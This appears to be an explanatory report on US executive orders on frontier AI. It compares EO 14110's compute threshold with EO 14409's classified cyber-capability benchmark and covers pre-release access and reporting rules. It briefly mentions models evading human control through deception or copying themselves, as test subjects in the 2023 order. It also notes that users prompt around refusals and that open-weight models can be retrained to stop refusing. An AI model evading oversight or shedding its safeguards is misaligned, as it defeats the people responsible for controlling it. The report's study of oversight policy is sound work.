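# Why US executive orders on AI apply to future models rather than current ones, and how compute and capability set their scope

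## Which US executive orders cover advanced AI models, and what can such an order do?

Two US executive orders deal specifically with the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order (EO) 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of very large models to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed EO 14409, under which developers may let the government examine models with strong hacking abilities before release. The two administrations disagreed about much of AI policy and defined the models covered differently, but both orders apply mainly to models that developers had not yet released when the president signed.

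### What an executive order can do

According to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, an executive order is a written directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action on policy or management. Each order has a number, appears in the Federal Register (the government's official daily journal) and cites the authority for issuing it.

The president can instruct the Secretary of Commerce because the Secretary works for the president. To impose a duty on a private company, however, the president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress. For a duty such as business reporting, that authority in practice has to come from a statute. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it held that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order because neither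 Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power.

EO 14110 shows how a president works within the limit. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from AI companies under the Defense Production Act, rather than ordering the companies to report himself. Congress passed that act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president steer industry toward the needs of national defense and collect information from companies for that purpose. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ties the reports to the act's concern with supply, stating that their aim is to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

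Biden used another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover companies that rent out computing power. The act gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. He directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious hacking.

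EO 14409 also relies on existing powers. One section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it lists existing criminal statutes to use, including those on computer intrusion and wire fraud. The president can change prosecutors' priorities, but only Congress can create a new federal crime. Congress also controls funding, and the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for Congress, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that EO 14409 relies on existing appropriations. The order requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the department had not specifically requested funds for it in the 2027 budget.

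Much of an order's content applies only to the government. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies EO 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. The order is best known for its demands on AI companies, but the reporting duty for model developers and its technical thresholds fit on one of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. The rest covers subjects such as standards, federal hiring, civil rights and the agencies' own use of AI.

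A president can revoke an earlier president's executive order on the first day in office, without a vote in Congress. A statute lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Presidents use orders when they want to act quickly or when Congress has not acted, but companies subject to an order know that it may not outlast the administration.

### Terms for models and thresholds

An advanced AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what output the model produces from a given input. During training, computers process enormous quantities of data and gradually adjust the weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

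The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for very large and very small quantities. FLOP/s measures hardware speed, the number of these operations a machine can perform each second. EO 14110 used total operations to set thresholds for models and operations per second to set them for computing clusters. A cluster with the order's threshold capacity of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for most models. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the hardware's theoretical top speed.

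A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest of any model at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023, but newer models have since overtaken it. A model generation is one step in a developer's series of major models. Each is usually trained with more compute or better methods than the last. For example, GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-4 belong to different generations.

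Developers also differ in how they release models. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights on its own servers and sold access. Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model in July 2023, putting its weights online for download. A developer can change or withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so a rule that comes after an open-weight release has much less effect.

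Any rule for "advanced" models must define which models it covers. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute above which the rule applies. Before training begins, a developer can estimate from its own plans whether a model will exceed it. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability, such as being able to break into a test network without human help. Officials can apply it only once there is a model to test. If two developers use the same amount of compute, one to train a model mostly on fiction and the other mostly on software code, a compute threshold treats the two models alike, while a test of hacking ability would probably separate them.

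EO 14110 covered dual-use foundation models, which it described by their dangerous abilities, but it used training compute to decide who had to report. EO 14409 relies on capability alone. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of cyber capability.

### The orders from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Order | Bearing on advanced models |
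|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | EO 14110 (Biden) | Required reports from developers above a compute threshold |
| 20 January 2025 | EO 14148 (Trump) | Rescinded EO 14110 |
| 2 June 2026 | EO 14409 (Trump) | Called for a voluntary framework for pre-release access, with a capability threshold |
| 29 September 2026 | EO 14434 (Trump) | Made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI |

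Trump's account of the rescission differs slightly from the table. In EO 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, December 2025), he wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's policy through EO 14179, dated 23 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service attributes the rescission to EO 14148, which Trump signed three days earlier, on the day he took office. EO 14179 then set a new policy and required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order.

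EO 14409 came more than sixteen months later. Trump signed several orders on AI in the interval, but they mainly concerned other subjects, and none revived the reporting duty. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists one from July 2025 that keeps federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases".

The order of 29 September 2026, numbered 14434 according to Mills (2026), *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. SI covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), even though "superintelligence" in ordinary technical usage means a system far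 beyond human ability. The order leaves old rules, contracts and grants unchanged, and it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. The renaming therefore does not change which models EO 14409 covers.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same day, leading AI executives signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models. The accord is voluntary and is not an executive order. Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

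No order amending or replacing EO 14409 was publicly known by early December 2026. That summer, a draft order circulated inside the administration for a self-regulatory organization, through which the makers of state-of-the-art models would police themselves, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

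The larger change may come from Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale expects the new majorities to question companies about how they test models before release (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Hearings would not change EO 14409, but a new statute could make testing compulsory, and no later president could revoke that requirement by executive order.

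### Required reports and voluntary access

The two orders differ most in their force. Under EO 14110 a company developing a dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to keep the government informed about three matters:

- its current and planned training, with the measures protecting that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
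- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

EO 14110's reporting provisions required companies to report, but not to get permission before they trained or released a model, or to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. The order did not set up a licensing system, although critics sometimes wrote as though it had.

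EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. It can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can help choose those partners, which might include operators of critical infrastructure. The government can therefore receive the model itself, whereas under EO 14110 it received documents about a model. But EO 14409 compels less than EO 14110 did, because a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule in the order. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out.

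Trump also limited how officials may read the order. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore can't cite that section as its authority for a licensing scheme, but Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep any powers they already have under existing statutes.

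How voluntary the framework is in practice is harder to judge, because the government finished it in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written in mid-October, described it as a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered. A company may feel unable to refuse a request from a government that buys its products and controls its exports, whatever section 3(c) provides. Still, a developer that stays out of the 2026 framework is not breaking the law, whereas one that ignored a Commerce Department demand under the Defense Production Act would have been.

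### Reaching the next models and not the present ones

Both orders have prospective scope, meaning they cover models that developers train or release after the rule is made, but not those already in use. One way a government can do this is to exempt by date whatever already exists, which is known as grandfathering. The renaming order does this on a small scale by leaving the wording of existing contracts and grants unchanged.

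EO 14110's reporting duty would have covered models already on the market if their training had used enough compute, but officials said none had reached the threshold. EO 14409's main request applies to the weeks before a model's release, so it doesn't cover models that have already been released, however capable they are.

A compute threshold stays fixed while developers use more compute, so one that no model reaches this year may cover every major new model a few years later. A request for access before release applies to each new model, but it misses a model whose dangerous abilities are discovered only after release. In either case, a future model soon becomes a current one, with millions of users or with its weights on computers around the world. What does a government gain by writing rules for future models rather than current ones, and how long can such a rule keep singling out the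 models it was meant to cover?

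## How did the 2023 order use training compute to reach only future models?

Section 3 of EO 14110 defined a dual-use foundation model by its size, training and dangerous abilities, without mentioning compute. Section 4.2 required companies to report on such models, but until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied only above a set amount of training compute. No developer was publicly known to have released a model that large by October 2023. The threshold therefore excluded existing models, while the definition alone might have covered some of them. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, the order was the first working example of a compute threshold.

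### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Under section 3(k), printed in the Federal Register, a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that meets five conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data. A model trained only on chess games would fail this condition, whereas one trained on a large share of the public web would meet it.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", a kind of training in which the data supply the right answers. A language model, for instance, predicts the next word of a text, and the computer then adjusts the weights according to the word that actually follows.
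- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People can apply it across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such risks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception. The order introduces these examples with "such as by", so the list is open and officials could have argued for other risks.

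A model with a dangerous ability meets the definition even if it has safeguards meant to keep users from reaching that ability, such as training to refuse requests for help with weapons. Users often find prompts that get around a refusal, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. The definition also covers models that could easily be modified to show a dangerous ability, so a developer can't avoid it by leaving out a short final round of training that would bring the ability out.

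The first four conditions are mostly factual, and a developer can check them in its own records. For the fifth, the order sets no test or passing score. It does not specify what counts as a "high level" of performance or as substantial help to a non-expert. Commerce had to turn this condition into something usable. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought experts did not yet know how to do that.

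### What companies had to report

The reporting duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so it began before a model existed. Because of the word "potential", a company could not wait to report until tests showed that the finished model was dangerous. Each company had to keep the government informed about its training, its control of the weights and its red-team results.

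The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. In the meantime, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them;
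- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could copy or spread itself.

*Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, an Understanding AI article written the day after the signing, described the tests themselves as mandatory. The order's interim wording is weaker, since it covers testing "that the company has conducted". Read literally, it did not require a company that had run no tests to report any results.

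The order also did not say what would happen if a model did badly in testing. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CNBC that companies would have to let her department judge whether their precautions were enough, but the order did not explicitly give the department power to act on that judgment. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, told Henshall that the consequences of a failed test were "totally unclear". Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, called even compulsory disclosure a "very aggressive" use of the Defense Production Act that developers might challenge in court. He thought a challenge unlikely because almost all the companies affected were already working with the government voluntarily.

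The order separately required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Because the requirement covered possession, it applied to clusters already running as well as future ones. The section on models had no exemption by date either.

### The interim thresholds

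Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define the conditions that made models and clusters subject to reporting, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the thresholds in the order applied.

For most models, the threshold was more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations are calculations with whole numbers. Because the order counted both kinds, developers could not stay under the threshold by switching number formats.

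For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. Understanding AI linked the lower threshold to the fear that terrorists could use such models to modify a virus. Far more developers could afford a training run of this size.

The order covered a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by data center networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. The networking requirement helps to separate training clusters from ordinary server halls, because the chips training one large model have to exchange results constantly. Reaching that speed required roughly 100,000 of the best AI chips of 2023, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second.

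Under the order, US cloud companies would report a foreign customer's training run if the model required more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster of this kind. The report would identify the customer and disclose that the run existed.

During the interim period, the reporting duty covered a general-purpose model only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this threshold as "both necessary and sufficient", so how dangerous a model was had no effect on whether it was covered. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for its strictest category, but a model below that threshold can still qualify on other grounds.

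### Calculating a model's training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model processes text. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations. For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, only the parameters in use count.

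Suppose a company plans a model with 10^12 parameters and uses all of them for every token. Training on each token takes 6 × 10^12 operations, so the model reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. If the company trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If it trains on 20 trillion, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the company has to report.

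Models on the market in 2023 were well below this:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, largest version | 7 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^12 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | Not published | Not published | About 2 × 10^25 (estimate) | 20% |
| Hypothetical model | 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 10^26 | 100% |

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute. Understanding AI reported a rumored figure of 2 × 10^25, and Henshall cited an estimate from the research organization Epoch that GPT-4 had used a fifth of the threshold. The two figures agree, though they may not be independent. Even at twice that figure, GPT-4 would have been under the threshold.

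The gap excluded every known model but was small relative to how fast training compute was growing. Epoch had found that the compute used to train AI models had doubled every six months for a decade. At that pace, it grows fivefold in about fourteen months, less than the time between some model generations.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calculated that a training run at the order's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $104 million, and one at the EU's threshold of 10^25 about $10.4 million. He wrote that very few US companies had probably spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million. He expected the EU's threshold to cover more companies than its drafters anticipated.

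### What officials said about the next generation

A senior administration official told journalists that, as the official understood it, the threshold would not catch any system then on the market. The official called it "a primarily forward-looking action for the next generation of models", CIO Dive reported. A senior official also said the White House had not considered restricting systems that were already public, such as by removing them from marketplaces.

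CIO Dive wrongly gave the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations per second, which measures hardware speed, not training compute. The error was common, and the Associated Press story *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (KSL, 2024) repeated it almost a year later.

Scharre told Henshall that, at a briefing on the order, an administration official explained that the administration had set the threshold so that current models would fall below it but the next generation of state-of-the-art models probably would not. This account is second-hand, and Henshall did not name the official. It goes further than the statement in CIO Dive because it describes excluding current models as the administration's aim, not just an effect of the number. Both remarks concern the general threshold of 10^26, so neither shows that the much lower threshold for biological models excluded every model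 in use.

Critics objected that the order left out existing models. The AI company Cohere warned in *The Limits of Thresholds* that governments might overlook immediate and near-term risks if they used thresholds that existing models were unlikely to meet.

### Why 10^26?

The order gives no reason for setting the threshold at 10^26. The reasons for using compute at all are better documented. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was convinced of compute's importance before he joined the White House in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he traced this view to work on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance mathematically to the resources used to train it. A leading paper on them appeared in 2020, and GPT-3 followed in May of that year, giving him further evidence that bigger investments in training would produce more capable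 models. However, Buchanan was mainly explaining the administration's controls on chip exports to China, and his account doesn't explain why the order used 10^26 rather than, say, 5 × 10^25.

KSL reported that the people who wrote the order and a similar California bill acknowledged that the compute threshold was an imperfect starting point for separating the best systems of the day from the next generation. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for AI safety rules, defended it as "sort of the best thing we have" for judging whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. Understanding AI called the threshold arbitrary.

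The most likely explanation is that officials wanted a round number just above the largest known models. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered it, and 10^26 is the next power of ten. This fits what Scharre heard at the briefing. If so, the threshold was based on the size of the largest models in 2023. Nobody had shown that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations, and nothing in the public record suggests that officials believed it does.

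### Whether the definition could have covered existing models

The definition in Section 3(k) contains no date. If the order had included it without a compute threshold, companies would have had to ask whether models they had already released met the definition.

The largest version of Llama 2 met the first four conditions, with 70 billion parameters and training on a broad collection of text. GPT-4 almost certainly met them too, since GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters, though OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size. Whether either model qualified would have depended on the fifth condition, dangerous ability, and the evidence for that was thin in 2023. Understanding AI noted that chatbots seemed largely to summarize information from the open web, which a determined terrorist might have found with ordinary searches. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the California bill, made a similar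 point in 2024 about his own threshold of 10^26. In a passage that KSL quoted, he wrote that it excluded many models that, on the evidence at the time, lacked the ability to cause critical harm.

Most existing models would probably have fallen outside the definition on that evidence, but an official had some room to argue for including one. The list of risks was open-ended, and the definition covered what a model could do after easy modification. Dangerous abilities of that kind were hard to rule out for an open-weight model, which anyone could retrain.

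The reporting duty itself would have covered an older model that met the order's definition, as long as its developer was also working on a new one. The duty applied to companies that were developing models, and the leading developers all were. These companies had to report who held the weights of "any dual-use foundation models" and how "any developed" one had performed in red-team tests.

So the definition could have reached existing models, but only after someone had decided that a particular model was dangerous enough. The order provided no procedure for deciding that case by case, so each company would have had to judge its own products. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that when a rule's scope is uncertain, some companies will likely comply when they don't need to, and others will break the rule without meaning to. Because the order set a compute threshold,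 OpenAI only had to know how much compute it had used to train GPT-4 and did not have to argue with the government over whether the model was dangerous.

### The reports of 2024

The order gave Commerce until 28 January 2024 to start requiring reports. On 26 January, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Major AI developers and providers of computing power responded, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a September 2024 note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

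The public has not seen what the companies reported. The Defense Production Act makes such information confidential unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the survey whether any company was already training a model above 10^26 operations in early 2024, or what the companies' red-team tests had found.

In December 2024, Buchanan said the administration had completed all of the order's deliverables on time and described its approach to AI as a light touch (transcript in CSIS's *International AI Policy*, 2024). The survey's date supports his claim about timing, at least for this part of the order. "Light touch" is fair in that few companies received the survey, although those that did were required to answer it.

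### The proposed reporting rule

The order called for ongoing information, which a single survey could not provide. On 9 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a proposal for a permanent system, and it published the proposal two days later in the Federal Register (2024). The BIS announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the January survey a pilot.

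BIS justified the rule on military supply grounds, as the Defense Production Act required. Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were starting to build AI models into their products. The government therefore needed to know how many US companies could supply dual-use foundation models, how reliable the models were, and whether an enemy could disable or misuse them.

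The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster, or if they planned to do either within six months.

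Companies had to file notifications in mid-January, April, July and October, each covering the following six months. For example, if a company knew in April that it would start a large run in September, it had to tell BIS by 15 April. BIS would then send questions about the training, the security of the weights, the red-team results and anything else relevant to safety or national security, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The government would have known about any run planned well ahead three to six months before training began. A company with nothing further to report still had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

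BIS kept the general threshold of 10^26 but changed or clarified several other details:

| Subject | EO 14110's interim conditions | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Biological models | Reports above 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | One data center | No such condition |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | Above 10^20, "without sparsity" |
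| Counting | Integer or floating-point operations | A multiplication with an addition counts as two operations |

The sparsity condition concerns skipping zeros to speed up calculations. Chip makers often advertise the higher speed this allows, but BIS wanted the speed without it. Because the proposal dropped the location test, a company could not avoid reporting a cluster by dividing it between neighboring buildings with fast links. The proposal also defined training broadly enough to include the later stages in which developers refine a model with human feedback, so the compute for those stages counted toward the total.

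The proposed rule's trigger was more strictly forward-looking than the order's. EO 14110's interim condition covered any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, whenever that had happened. Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to notify BIS when it conducted or planned a training run. A model whose training had ended before the rule took effect would not have triggered a notification by itself, although BIS could have asked about it once the company reported a new run.

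BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them technology companies with ample resources. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. The range is surprisingly wide given that BIS already had answers to its own survey, and BIS may have chosen it to avoid revealing them. BIS also stated that the order's compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch's public tracking of large models rather than the survey. More than ten months after the order, the government still regarded the rule as one for future models. It expected the rule to cover more companies as the technology advanced, unless Commerce changed the threshold.

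BIS accepted public comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, so the quarterly reports never began. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) records the rule only as a proposal.

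## How does the 2026 order use capability to decide which models are covered?

EO 14409 grew out of worry about an existing model, whereas the 2023 order was based on a forecast about the next generation. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability, which, according to The Decoder, could severely harm the economy and national security if misused. Anthropic estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months, and OpenAI soon announced models with similar abilities.

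On that estimate, the government had two years at most to strengthen its own networks and those of banks, hospitals and utilities. Much of the order deals with this work. Section 3, on frontier models, sets up a way for the government and selected defenders to use the strongest models before everyone else.

### From Mythos to the June order

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May, White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, but without the power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes discussions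 in Washington of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

The government already had early access to some models. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to provide NIST with major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service, and on 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers also ran their own early-access programs, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets trusted defenders use a model before its wide release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, presents the order as a response to such programs that standardized what the companies were already doing. The order also had an intelligence agency set a threshold and gave the government a say in who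 else gets a model early.

The administration withdrew a draft of the order on 21 May. The draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. The difference matters a great deal because companies now release models so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly in early July and began releasing its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A 90-day review of Astra would have had to start in early June, before the public had GPT-5.6.

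### The benchmark and the threshold

Section 3, as published by the White House, gave officials 60 days to build a process for testing models and design a framework for developers who want to take part. Three departments share the work: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, which would have written the testing guidance under Biden's order, has only a consulting role.

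Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored so that testers can compare models. Hacking tasks might include finding an unknown flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it, or spreading from one computer to the rest of a practice network. Nobody outside the process knows which tasks the NSA chose or how it scores them.

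The choice of the NSA is easier to explain than the Treasury's place as first on the list. The NSA breaks codes and does much of the government's most advanced cyber work. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models.

Officials then have to determine the threshold at which a model should count as a covered frontier model. The NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Read strictly, this means that the NSA Director decides where the threshold lies, and the order doesn't separately name who decides whether a particular model is above it. Most commentators assume that the NSA Director makes both decisions.

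The order sets no compute figure, minimum number of parameters or condition about training data, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it doesn't define "covered frontier model." The text's only indication of which models are covered is what the tests measure, which is hacking ability. A small model that is very good at hacking could therefore be covered when a much larger one that is poor at it could be excluded.

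Section 3(a) is narrower than the 2023 definition because its tests concern only cyber capability. The 2023 definition also named biological and other weapons and the evasion of human control. Under the 2026 order's wording, a model that made it far easier to produce a dangerous biological virus but was no good at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model.

Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model did. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, objected to this on X. He argued that developers can refuse to hand over a model but can't refuse the label, which the NSA can apply using a test they can neither see nor contest (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026).

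Koopman is right about the wording, but the label "covered frontier model" alone imposes no duty. The order uses it to decide which models the early-access arrangements are for. Section 2 also uses it to help defenders, by directing CISA to make it easier, where appropriate, for agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities to use covered frontier models. A model good at finding flaws is as useful to people repairing a system as to people attacking it, and the order treats covered models as both tools for defense and a source of danger.

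### Access before release

The options that section 3(b) gives developers all come before general release. Developers can ask whether a model "under development" is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as the last month before a model's release. If a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The wording fits less well if the company has no partner stage, in which case the 30 days presumably count back from the public release.

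The order doesn't exempt existing models by date. The NSA could run its benchmark on a model that has been on sale for a year and conclude that it is above the threshold. But the developer would have nothing to offer under section 3(b), which covers government access before release and the choice of early users. The order's prospective scope comes from the kind of help it requests. Ten days after the signing, when the administration wanted to restrict two Anthropic models that were already public, the Commerce Department used export controls instead.

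Participants have moved toward involving the government late in a model's development, though the words "under development" might suggest earlier involvement, perhaps during training. At a meeting in August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This timing suits a capability test because developers keep training a model until shortly before release, so a version tested earlier may lack an ability that the released version has. It also means that the government learns of a model later than it would have under the 2023 order, which required companies to report even planned training.

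The order doesn't specify what happens at the end of the 30 days. It doesn't require officials to give a verdict, and it gives them no power to demand changes or delay the release. The Congressional Research Service questions whether a month is long enough to identify the risks. It also warns that companies should expect more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that a collection of sensitive details about the best models would attract attackers.

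### The framework of August 2026

The 60-day deadline passed on Saturday 1 August. The following Monday, a White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by then. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the official would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and that the official said the administration was dealing with "many more" companies.

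On 4 August, White House staff went through the text with invited companies. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement. Most public information about it comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings and spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Subject | EO 14409 | Framework, as described to reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
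| Open-weight models | No mention | Outside the framework for now |
| Handling of the model | "Appropriate" security and confidentiality requirements | High-security storage, limits on employees' access, detailed logs of who uses the model |
| When to submit | While "under development" | As near to public release as possible |
| Officials involved | NSA Director decides, after consulting others | Officials from across the administration review the model |
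| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | Names and criteria not public |

The framework's description of covered models differs from the order's in ways that could change which ones qualify. "National security risks" might include weapons as well as hacking. "State-of-the-art" depends on how a model compares with others, so a model could lose that status when a rival overtakes it, even if its hacking ability hasn't changed. A company that matched Mythos Preview a year or two late might then fall outside the framework. Axios' sources said that the text doesn't clearly define either term, and they expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out. If their account is accurate, the framework is limited even more narrowly to the newest models than the order is.

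Reports have sometimes confused what is classified with what is only unpublished. The order classifies the benchmarking process. Axios describes the threshold as classified too, but the order doesn't include this. It is plausible, since a passing score on a secret test means little without the test. The order doesn't classify the framework, but the White House chose not to release it. The official who spoke to Axios said that having unclassified documents "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

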